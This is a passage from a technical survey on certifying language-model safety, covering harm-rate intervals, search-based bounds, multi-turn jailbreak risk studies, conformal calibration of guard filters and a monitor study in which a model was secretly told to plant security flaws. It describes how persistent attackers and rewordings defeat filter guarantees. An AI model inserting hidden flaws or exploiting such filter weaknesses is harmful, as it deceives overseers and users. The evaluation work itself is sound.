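A tester who cares only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% error on that side. The limit for 1,000 samples then falls to 0.30%, but a limit of one in a million still takes about 3 million samples, not much less than the 3.7 million needed for a two-sided interval. If an answer has 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, generating 3.7 million answers to one wording of one question costs about $18,000.

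A simpler, widely taught interval assumes the errors follow a bell curve. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies programs trained by reinforcement learning, warns that such intervals contain the true value far too rarely when that value is close to zero. If the sample has no harmful answers, the simple formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, however few answers the tester drew. The Clopper-Pearson interval is correct at every sample size, but it requires independent draws with the same probability of harm. Testers can get close to this by starting a new conversation for each draw, as long as the developer doesn't change the system during testing.

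The tester should also fix the number of draws in advance. Someone who checks the interval after every answer and stops when it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. For continuous monitoring, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate with the chosen probability. Each interval is wider than one calculated for a fixed number of draws.

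### Repeated attempts

A model with a harm rate of 0.37% would give at least one harmful answer in 97.5% of runs of 1,000 answers, so a first run with no harmful answers can't rule out a model that would fail nearly every repeat of the same test.

Popular services run a model far more than 1,000 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can pass a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repetition by sending 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer, both with one answer built by always choosing the most probable token and with 10,000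 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could again come from the judge's false alarms. One false alarm per 10,000 harmless answers would be enough to flag 63% of the requests, but the judge flagged only 17.9% of them for Olmo. Unless the judge raises far more false alarms on the other models' refusals, most of the increase for the two Llama models and Qwen is real.

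Attack success can also grow more slowly than the formula for independent attempts predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong prompt injection attempt worked on Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, 4.7% of the time. The rate was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% each would give 38% and 99%. A likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over easy and hard cases, and attacks on the hard ones may fail all 100 times. Testers should therefore measure the risk from a persistent attacker at the relevant number of attempts.

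Angell and colleagues also offer a cheaper way to estimate very small risks. They steer the model's activations so that harmful answers become common, draw $k$ answers $y_i$ from the steered model, and correct for the steering:

$$\hat h(x_0)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i\mid x_0)}{Q(y_i\mid x_0)}\,J(x_0,y_i)$$

Here $P$ is the original model's probability of the answer and $Q$ is the steered model's. If steering makes a harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, that answer counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, the method can estimate risks of around one in 10,000. It requires the model's weights, and its estimates have no guaranteed margin of error. If the steered model hardly ever produces one kind of harmful answer that the original model does give, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample will contain no sign of the error.

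### Searching the tree of possible answers

Sampling does not use the exact probability of every token, which a developer can see. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. A program that visited the whole tree could add up the probabilities of the harmful answers and get $h(x_0)$ exactly. But with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, even the answers of 32 tokens are far too many to visit.

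Part of the tree is enough for a bound. Let $H$ be the total probability of the branches that the search has found to be harmful, and $S$ the total probability of the finished answers that it has found to be harmless. Whatever the rest of the tree contains,

$$H\le h(x_0)\le 1-S$$

Suppose the assistant opens its answer to the gas question with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. The search follows "Sorry" to a complete refusal that makes up 80% of that branch, so $S=72\%$. After "Sure", it finds a continuation with a 30% probability that gives a working instruction, so $H=3\%$. The harm rate must then be between 3% and 28%. The remaining 25% of the probability is unexplored, and exploring it can only raise $H$ or $S$. The bounds hold whatever rule of thumb the search uses to decide where to look, though a bad rule makes them looser.

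This argument requires that once the judge labels a partial answer harmful, no later words can change that label. A list of banned words meets this requirement. A judge that reads the whole answer may not, since it could label an answer harmful after a dangerous sentence and then harmless after the next sentence explains why nobody should do this.

BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues introduced in December 2025, computes both limits. It starts with $H=S=0$, so that the harm rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, and repeats three steps:

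1. Pick the unfinished partial answer with the highest probability.
2. Run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. Add the continuations that break the safety rule to $H$, add the answer to $S$ if it can end here without breaking the rule, and keep the other continuations for later.

To save memory, BEAVER drops very unlikely continuations but counts their probability as unresolved, so both limits stay valid at every step.

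Wadhwa and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models on prompts that might lead them to leak an email address, write insecure code, express stereotypes or produce toxic text. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER could prove, within 100 runs of the model, that at least 10% of answers to it would break the rule against the behavior being tested. The table gives the share of risky prompts for four of the models.

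| Model | Leaked email address | Insecure code | Stereotypes | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0% | 43.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 59.0% | 40.7% | 60.9% | 65.4% |
| Phi-4 | 57.0% | 13.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% | 5.7% |

Risk depends heavily on the task, so a single safety score for each model would hide much of the variation. Low risk figures are harder to interpret than high ones. On Llama 3.2-3B, the search nearly always used up its 100 runs before the upper and lower bounds came close together, and Wadhwa and colleagues warn that a longer search would probably find more risk. The memory-saving step also left 2% to 8% of the probability unresolved on average. With these settings, BEAVER can prove that a prompt is dangerous but usually can't prove that harm is rarer than a few percent.

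On three of the tasks, BEAVER found 2.5 to 3.3 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with ten times its budget. On the email task, where answers were shortest, it found about the same number. Wadhwa and colleagues' conclusion that sampling is the wrong tool for assessing risk is too strong, because their sampling method adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers it has seen and ignores how often harmful ones come up. If 15 of 30 sampled answers are harmful, a Clopper-Pearson interval puts the harm rate above 31%, though with 95% confidence rather than certainty.

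In July 2026, Nazeri and colleagues described a search that computes only a lower bound and looks for much rarer harm. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction associated with harm. The search then extends partial answers that are fairly probable and close to that direction. Whenever the judge flags a partial answer, the search adds that answer's probability to the bound and stops extending the answer.

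In one experiment, the prompt asked Llama 3.2-3B for the ingredients of a dangerous substance, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three banned terms. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling produced about 70 short answers, none of them harmful, which gave an interval of 0% to 5.2% for the harm rate. The tree search proved a harm rate of at least 0.00004%, or about one in 2.4 million. The true rate could still be anywhere between that lower limit and 5.2%, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. For Phi-4, on a similar prompt, the proven lower limit was about two in 100 trillion. At that rate, a service that answered the prompt a billion times a day could go more than a century without a harmful answer, but the true rate may be far higher.

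A lower bound can disprove a safety claim. If a developer claims that harmful answers to this prompt occur less than once in ten million, the Llama result refutes the claim for the tested model and settings. The search also produces harmful answers that the developer can use in further training. But a small lower bound, even zero, is no evidence of safety, because the search may have missed harmful answers.

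Both methods multiply token probabilities, so an outsider can't run them on a closed model that reveals only its answers. Nazeri and colleagues' method also needs internal activations. A closed model's developer has access to both, but the experiments covered only short answers, with at most 48 tokens for BEAVER and 128 for Nazeri and colleagues' method. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers has a far larger tree of possible outputs.

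### Sampling whole conversations

Testers who see only finished answers can still use Clopper-Pearson intervals, even across many prompts. If they draw each prompt at random from a distribution $D$ and count the harmful answers, the interval covers the average harm rate over $D$.

Wadhwa and colleagues used this step to extend BEAVER. They placed each of 50 randomly generated jailbreak texts in front of the same request for private information and ran BEAVER on each combination. For Llama 3.2-3B, 29 of the 50 combinations were risky, meaning that the model breaks the rule at least 10% of the time. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 72% for the share of jailbreak texts in this distribution that are risky. With the same confidence, the average rate of violations over the distribution is at least 4.3% (43% × 10%).

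Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, apply the idea to whole conversations. Their method, C3LLM, dates from October 2025, and they revised the paper in February 2026. Because an attacker can split a harmful request over several questions, they define the risk as the probability that at least one answer in a randomly drawn conversation reveals the harmful information. They estimate it as follows:

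1. Choose a harmful goal. The main experiments use 28 goals that involve chemical or biological harm and 40 that involve cybercrime.
2. Have language models write 100 questions that are related to the goal but less openly harmful, and link questions with similar meanings.
3. Define a random procedure for choosing five questions in a row.
4. Run 50 independent conversations with the model under test.
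5. Have GPT-4o judge the answers, and compute a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from the number of harmful conversations.

The researchers tried four procedures for choosing questions. One picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak. Two follow the links between similar questions, and one of these always ends close to the harmful goal. The fourth tends to move closer to the goal when the model answers and to back away when it refuses. It adapts within a conversation, but each conversation starts from scratch, so the 50 results are still independent.

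For each procedure, Wang and colleagues report the median lower and upper limits over all goals of the same type. The table shows the results for whichever procedure had the highest lower limit.

| Model | Released | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 55.4% to 82.1% | 72.1% to 93.5% |
| Mistral Large 2407 | July 2024 | 55.4% to 82.1% | 65.2% to 89.2% |
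| Llama 3.3-70B | December 2024 | 21.2% to 48.8% | 43.2% to 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 10.1% to 33.7% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| Nova Premier | April 2025 | 1.3% to 16.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 has the worst result, with a lower bound above 70% for a typical cybercrime goal. C3LLM could also test Nova Premier and Claude Sonnet 4, which are closed models, because it needs only their answers. The researchers attribute Nova's low numbers largely to built-in guardrails that block content, so its intervals measure the model together with its filter. Testing the answers is an advantage when measuring this combination, since they are what a user would get. All six models are old, and the figures are weak evidence about their successors.

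Fifty conversations are too few to certify that a model is safe, though they can reveal a very unsafe one. Even if none of the fifty are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harmful conversations extends to 7.1%. Each model also has 272 of these intervals, one for each combination of goal and procedure, and on average as many as 14 of them could miss the true value.

The choice of distribution affects the result as much as the choice of model. On chemical and biological goals, DeepSeek-R1's interval is 55.4% to 82.1% with random questions and jailbreaks, but only 21.2% to 48.8% with the procedure that reacts to refusals. Both intervals can be correct because they measure risk under different distributions. None of the four procedures samples what real users or attackers do, so a certified risk of 70% doesn't mean that a service gives harmful answers in 70% of its conversations.

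### Predicting the first harmful answer

An operator may want to know how risky a new prompt is without drawing thousands of answers to it. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) define the time to unsafe sampling, $T$, as the number of answers up to and including the first harmful one. If each answer to a prompt has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, $T$ is 100 on average. For each new prompt $X$, their method predicts a lower bound $\hat T(X)$ on $T$ that holds for a chosen share of prompts.

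$T$ can be so large that nobody can keep sampling until every prompt has produced a harmful answer. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients survived until the trial ended, and survival analysis can use such incomplete records. Davidov and colleagues first train a model to predict $T$ from the text of the prompt, then correct its predictions with a separate set of $n$ calibration prompts, much as a developer can use calibration data to set a filter's threshold.

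For a target of 90%, $\alpha$ is 10%. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(T\ge\hat T(X)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\log\frac1\delta}$$

and it holds for all but a share $\delta$ of the calibration sets that the researchers might have drawn. The number $\gamma$ reflects how thinly they spread their sampling budget. If they can afford to sample answers for only a random tenth of the calibration prompts, each of those prompts has to stand in for ten, and $\gamma=10$. With 20,000 calibration prompts and $\delta=5\%$, the promised 90% falls to about 87% for $\gamma=1$ and to 72% for $\gamma=10$.

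In the main experiment, Llama 3.2-1B completed about 99,000 sentence openings, producing some 30 million completions, and an automated classifier decided which were toxic. The method came close to the 90% target at every budget, and its bounds became more informative as the budget grew. Once calibrated, the predictor runs only once per new prompt. Davidov and colleagues suggest that operators could use it to set usage limits or to apply stronger checks to prompts with a low $\hat T$. The answers to one prompt don't have to be independent, so the method can cover an attacker who revises a prompt after each failure, as long as the attackers in the calibration data behave the same way.

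The 90% is an average over prompts, so $\hat T$ could still be far too high for every question about the gas. Davidov and colleagues also warn that the 90% may not hold within a group of prompts selected by their predicted limits. An operator who drops the extra checks for all prompts with a high $\hat T$ is selecting such a group.

### New wordings and mistaken judges

Each of these bounds covers one prompt or one distribution of prompts, and small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model answers harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading hostility towards foreigners, they estimated that Llama 3.1-8B answers harmfully about once in eight million tries, but for one rewording the estimate was 28%. A tester could spend $18,000 collecting 3.7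 million harmless answers to the original wording without learning how often the model answers the reworded request harmfully.

Statisticians can extrapolate from many wordings to new ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest risk among a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set, and used this to forecast harmful behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Angell and colleagues similarly used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, with good results. These forecasts don't cover an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works, because such prompts no longer come from the same source as the tested ones.

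The judge's mistakes affect all the bounds too, because a confidence interval from judged answers covers the rate of harmful verdicts. If the judge misses a share $m$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the measured rate $r$ is

$$r=(1-m)\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the true rate. Missed answers lower the measured rate, so an upper limit on $r$ may be too low for $p$. False alarms have the opposite effect. With $p=0.1\%$, $m=30\%$ and $f=0.5\%$, the measured rate is 0.57%, and nearly nine in ten of the flagged answers are harmless. A lower limit on harm is then no longer safe to rely on either.

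*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds these errors into the test. The developer estimates $m$ and $f$ from a small set of answers labelled by people, then calculates what $r$ would be if $p$ were exactly at the permitted limit. The model is certified only if the measured rate is clearly lower, after allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates. This works best when the permitted limit is fairly high, such as the 25% in one of the paper's examples. To certify a harm rate below 0.1% with a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the developer would have to know $f$ to within about 0.1 percentage points, which takes around 40,000 human-labelled harmless answers. Having people reread only the flagged answers takes much less work, but it doesn't find the harmful answers that the judge missed, which are among thousands of unflagged ones.

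Researchers disagree about whether a judge's error rates measured on one set of answers apply to another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a similar correction and shows that it stays accurate when the tested answers differ from the labelled ones, under an assumption about the judge that the paper calls mild and realistic. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* argues that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so evaluators can't in general apply rates measured on one system to another. For jailbreaks, the second view seems safer, because a developer who has measured the judge only on ordinary answers doesn't know how often it will miss harmful answers that open with a refusal.

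## Setting a filter's threshold to keep average harm below a target

A guard classifier usually returns a risk score, and the developer must choose the score at which the filter blocks an answer. Lowering this threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), sets the threshold from labelled examples so that average harm stays below a target. It needs only the scores and labels, so a business that builds on a closed model can use it.

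### Choosing the threshold

The developer collects $n$ past answers, has a judge label each one harmful or harmless, and runs the classifier on them. Let $L_i(\lambda)=1$ if answer $i$ is harmful and scores below the threshold $\lambda$, so that the filter would let it through, and $L_i(\lambda)=0$ otherwise. For a target $\alpha$, the method picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

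The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen answer as a failure of the filter.

With 199 calibration examples and a 2% target, the filter may let at most three harmful answers through, because $(3+1)/200=2\%$. Suppose 30 of the 199 answers are harmful, and the four lowest scores among them are 0.08, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.31. The threshold is then 0.31, and the filter blocks every answer scoring 0.31 or higher. A higher threshold would let a fourth harmful answer through, and $5/200=2.5\%$ exceeds the target.

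If 40 of the 169 harmless answers also score 0.31 or more, the filter blocks 67 answers in all, or 34%. The formula has no penalty for blocking harmless answers, so even a poor classifier can meet the target if it blocks enough answers.

Stricter targets require more labeled examples. With $n$ examples, the adjusted average is at least $1/(n+1)$, even if no harmful answer gets through. A 2% target therefore requires at least 49 examples, a 0.1% target 999, and a one-in-a-million target 999,999. With fewer examples, no threshold meets the target, and the method falls back on the strictest setting, which blocks everything.

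### What the guarantee covers

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the chosen threshold $\hat\lambda$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big]\le\alpha$$

The probability that the next answer is harmful and passes the filter is at most $\alpha$. The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition.

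In the example, exchangeability makes the next case equally likely to be any of the 200. If someone could see all 200 and picked the loosest threshold that lets at most four harmful answers through, the next case would have at most a 4 in 200 chance of being one of them. The developer can't see the next case, so they allow only three failures among the other 199, which gives a threshold at least as strict.

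This last step requires that a stricter threshold never increases harm. A filter that only blocks answers meets this condition, but the condition can fail if the system replaces blocked answers with another model's answers, which may themselves be harmful. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They fix this by using, for each threshold, the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one.

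Like other average-case guarantees, this one doesn't cover each prompt separately. It doesn't cover each threshold either, because the average is also taken over possible calibration sets, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. If scores don't tie and harmful answers are reasonably common, about 44% of calibration sets of 199 samples give a threshold with a true rate above 2%, and about 4% give one above 4%. To be 95% confident that a particular threshold keeps the true rate at or below 2%, a developer would have to let through none of the calibration set's harmful answers, instead of three.

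### When future cases are different

An adaptive attacker breaks exchangeability by learning from failures. If someone rewords the gas question until an answer with instructions scores below 0.31, the failures come first and the successes later, so the order is no longer random. Once the attacker finds a wording that works, every repeat can succeed. If such attackers send 5% of all requests, and 2% of the other requests get harmful answers past the filter, the overall rate of harmful answers can rise to 6.9%.

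A new group of users can have the same effect without meaning any harm. Suppose a company calibrates its filter mostly on English and then launches in a language where the classifier gives harmful answers lower scores. The old threshold will let more harmful answers through.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a developer can correct for some changes in traffic by weighting the calibration cases. If one language grows from 10% to 50% of traffic, each calibration case in that language counts five times as much as before. The developer has to know these weights, and a given prompt must carry the same risk as it did during calibration. Weighting can't correct for a new kind of jailbreak if the calibration set contains no examples of it.

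They also prove a bound for arbitrary changes, but it adds a penalty for every calibration case. The penalty is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is only 0.5% between each of the 199 cases and the next one, the limit rises from 2% to more than 100%.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid conformal risk control method. The improved method still requires exchangeable cases and a fixed model, so a developer who updates the assistant has to calibrate again.

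### Several limits at once

If one threshold must satisfy limits on several kinds of harm, the developer can calculate a threshold for each and use the strictest. Filters applied in sequence are harder to calibrate, because the first threshold determines which answers reach the second filter. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) solves this by setting the thresholds in order of priority, with small corrections for the uncertainty in the earlier ones.

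The experiment used answers from Alpaca-7B, an older open-weight model, to questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with 500 cases for calibration and 500 for testing. Two of the three filters used harm scores from Llama Guard, and the third measured how uncertain the model was about its wording. If any score exceeded its threshold, the system returned a fixed refusal.

The limits in this experiment apply to the unhelpfulness of refusals, as measured by a reward model. Joshi and colleagues varied each filter's limit from 10% to 50% of the highest unhelpfulness score in the calibration data, and the average scores over ten random splits came close to the limits. These scores don't translate directly into a share of prompts refused, and the experiment doesn't limit the harm that gets through.

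A looser filter refuses less and so meets its limit more easily, which reverses the usual meaning of caution. In a small simulation with 20 calibration cases and a limit of 0.23 on each of two losses, a simpler version of MultiRisk without the conformal correction averaged 0.243 and 0.665. MultiRisk averaged 0.085 and 0. The second loss was zero because MultiRisk set the second filter so that it never triggered, which would be the least safe setting if that filter were meant to stop harmful answers.

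### Holding back a phone agent's actions

*CORA*, the safeguard for phone-operating agents, does put the limit on harm. One model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, based on the screen and the user's original goal. The system keeps that goal fixed so text on the screen can't replace it. Actions that score above the threshold go to a second model, which can cancel the action, ask the user to confirm it, or tell the agent to reconsider.

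The table shows results for 1,075 held-out cases with a 5% target.

| Threshold | Harmful and carried out | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, fixed in advance | 0.56% | 14.23% |
| 0.9, fixed in advance | 1.86% | 10.98% |
| 0.952, set by conformal risk control | 2.42% | 10.05% |

The conformal threshold met the target and held back the fewest actions. But raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.952 let only ten more actions through, and six of them were harmful. Conformal risk control picks the loosest threshold that meets the target, even when a slightly stricter one would prevent much more harm and hold back few additional harmless actions.

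The percentages are shares of all proposed actions. Of the actions the agent carried out, 2.7% were harmful. The theorem also covers only the decision to carry out an action or hold it back, and a held-back action can still go ahead later. In a separate comparison at fixed thresholds, harm was 4.4% to 5.2% with the second model. When simple rules replaced that model, harm was 8.4% to 8.6%, well above the 5% target.

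The researchers also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks. On the harmful tasks, harmful steps that went ahead made up 4.37% of all steps under CORA, compared with 3.58% for the agent AutoGLM without CORA. CORA carried out 79.8% of steps and AutoGLM 44.4%. The researchers call this share the "Goal Achievement Rate", but it doesn't measure whether the agent finished the task. On the harmless tasks, the second model intervened in 0.42% of steps, so ordinary users would rarely notice the interventions. People wrote the benchmark tasks separately from the calibration data, so the theorem doesn't apply to these results.

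### When no threshold is good enough

A filter can only remove answers, which limits what calibration can achieve. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the smallest share of answers that any filter must withhold to meet a target $\alpha$ for the average loss among the answers it returns. Let $\mu$ be the average loss without a filter, $M$ the largest possible loss, and $p$ the share of answers returned. The returned answers contribute at most $\alpha p$ to the average, and the withheld ones at most $M(1-p)$, so

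$$\mu\le\alpha p+M(1-p)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1-p\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}$$

If a jailbreak makes half of all answers harmful, a filter that must keep harmful answers to 2% of those returned has to withhold at least 49% of all answers. It can reach this minimum only if its score ranks every harmful answer above every harmless one. If the score carries no information about harm, half of the returned answers are harmful at any threshold, so the system can meet the target only by returning nothing.

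Kotte tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. The loss was the error rate, but the arithmetic is the same for harm. Kotte required confidence in each particular threshold, which is a stronger guarantee than the average one above. The simplest statistical bound certified 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of at most 20%. A bound that accounts for how much the losses vary certified 72, and one that treats the test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis certified 80.

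With the betting method, only one of 409 certified results across five random splits missed its target. Most failures to certify came from high error rates. For question answering, the average error rate was 62%, so a 10% target would require withholding at least 58% of answers.

Changing the data was much more damaging. In 16 tests, Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and used it on another, and 14 of the tests missed the 10% target. Unfiltered error rates on the new datasets were 40% to 84%, so even a perfect filter would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers to meet the target.

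### Adjusting the threshold as harm appears

Conformal decision theory drops the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, developed it for decisions such as steering a robot around pedestrians. After each decision the system observes the loss $\ell_t$, between 0 and 1, and updates its threshold:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\alpha-\ell_t)$$

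The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly the threshold adjusts. With $\alpha=2\%$ and $\eta=0.1$, a harmful answer that gets through lowers the threshold by 0.098, and any other outcome raises it by 0.002. It takes 49 cases without harm to offset one harmful answer, so the threshold stays steady only if harm occurs in one of every 50 cases on average.

For any sequence of cases, including one that an attacker chooses, the average loss after $t$ cases satisfies

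$$\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\ell_s\le\alpha+\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta+K}{t}$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is a threshold strict enough to bring the average loss down to the target within $K$ steps. For a filter with scores from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0 blocks everything immediately, so $\lambda_{\text{safe}}=0$ and $K=1$. If the threshold starts at 1, the average loss is at most 3.1% after 1,000 cases and at most 2.01% after 100,000.

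The bound needs no assumption about the data, but it requires feedback on whether each returned answer was harmful. It also limits only the total number of harmful answers, so a service with a million requests a day could give attackers 20,000 harmful answers daily and still meet a 2% target. An attacker could also keep the threshold so strict that ordinary users get few answers.

Kotte tried a similar updating rule on the 16 dataset changes, with seven step sizes, and it again missed the target in 14 tests. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which counts a withheld answer as harmless. A system that withholds 90% of its answers and gets 20% of the rest wrong has an average loss of 2% over all cases, but Kotte's target applies to the error rate among the answers given, which is 20%.

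Kotte proves that if a system gets feedback only on the answers it returns, no method can guarantee this stricter target under arbitrary changes in the data unless it returns nothing. A monitor that also received labels for withheld answers met the target in all 16 tests. On other data, where the target was achievable, it returned 65% to 97% of answers. Using this approach in a safety filter would require a person or an automated system to judge the blocked answers too.

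*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied conformal decision theory to language-model agents. For each of 300 programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions. The researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one about half the time. A weaker model reviewed and scored each solution ten times. The system chose a solution, then adjusted the weight of those reviews after it was told whether that solution was flawed.

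| Target for flawed solutions | Flawed solutions chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the least thorough solution | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but with a 5% target it solved only seven more tasks out of 300 than it would have by always choosing the least thorough solution. The researchers also knew immediately which solutions contained flaws, which a real operator usually wouldn't. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that labels may be sparse or unreliable in practice, and that a method for controlling long-run averages is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

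### Calibrating the sampling itself

A filter that blocks an answer leaves the user with nothing, even if the model could easily have written a harmless one. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) instead calibrates the choice among several answers, with the aim of reducing false claims. Earlier conformal methods handled false claims by deleting doubtful sentences from a finished answer, which sometimes left it incoherent.

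The system draws $M$ answers, discards those with a confidence score below a threshold $\tau$, and picks one of the rest at random. It also includes abstention as an option with a small fixed weight $\beta$. If $k$ answers pass, the probability of abstaining is

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+(1-\beta)k/M}$$

With ten answers and $\beta=1\%$, the system abstains 1% of the time if all ten pass, 9% if only one passes, and always if none do.

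Choosing $\tau$ is harder than setting an ordinary filter's threshold, because a stricter $\tau$ can increase the loss. If one correct and one false answer pass, raising $\tau$ may remove only the correct one. For each threshold, Emmenegger and colleagues therefore use the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one, and they find that this makes the system only negligibly more cautious. They prove that the average loss stays within the target. In experiments with biographies and mathematics problems, the answers were more useful than those from a method that deletes claims.

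The same approach should work for harm, with a harm judge measuring the loss and a refusal as the safe option. On the gas question, if one draft contained instructions and another a safety warning, the system could return the warning. But the proof still assumes that future prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts, so the guarantee does not cover a new jailbreak that makes harmful drafts score as well as harmless ones.

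## Proofs about steering generation with a safety budget

A calibrated filter keeps average harm below a target, so a few prompts can still produce harmful answers nearly every time. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to limit the harm in every answer by steering the model as it generates text. Their method, InferenceGuard, is probably the clearest attempt to turn reinforcement learning theory into a guarantee at inference time. Reinforcement learning usually changes a model's weights, but InferenceGuard leaves them fixed and uses the theory to choose among possible continuations. Transactions on Machine Learning Research published the paper in 2026 as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*.

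### Text generation as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning theory, a Markov decision process is a task made up of repeated choices. At each step, a decision-maker sees the current state, picks an action, pays a cost and moves to the next state. A policy is a rule for picking actions. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second kind of cost and a limit on its total. Ji and colleagues describe the writing of an answer in these terms:

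| Part of the process | In text generation |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt $x$ and the text so far, $y_{<t}$ |
| Action | The next token, $y_t$ |
| Task cost | Zero until the answer ends, then the negative of a reward model's score, so that helpful answers cost less |
| Safety cost | A cost model's score for the harm that the new token adds |
| Budget $d$ | The limit on an answer's total safety cost |

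The standard problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C_{\text{task}}\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C_{\text{safe}}\Big]\le d$$

The policy should make answers as helpful as possible on average while keeping the average total safety cost within the budget. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, gives later tokens slightly less weight.

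Like the statistical test at the end of training, this limit applies only to the average, so harmless answers can offset others that are far over the budget. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

It also occurs outside language models. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, trained programs to balance a simulated double pendulum. Two standard methods met the limit on average by keeping the safety cost low from some starting positions and doing little to limit it from others.

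### Tracking the remaining budget

Sootla and colleagues solved this by adding the remaining budget to the state, and InferenceGuard adapts their idea to text. The tracker $z$ starts at the full budget and falls with each safety cost:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-C_{\text{safe}}}{\gamma}$$

Without discounting, $\gamma=1$ and the tracker is a simple running balance. Suppose the assistant starts an answer with a budget of 10, and its first three sentences cost 4, 3 and 5. The balance falls to 6, then 3, then −2. Once the balance is zero or less, a penalty $n$ replaces the task cost:

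$$\tilde C_{\text{task}}=\begin{cases}C_{\text{task}} & \text{if } z>0\\ n & \text{if } z\le 0\end{cases}$$

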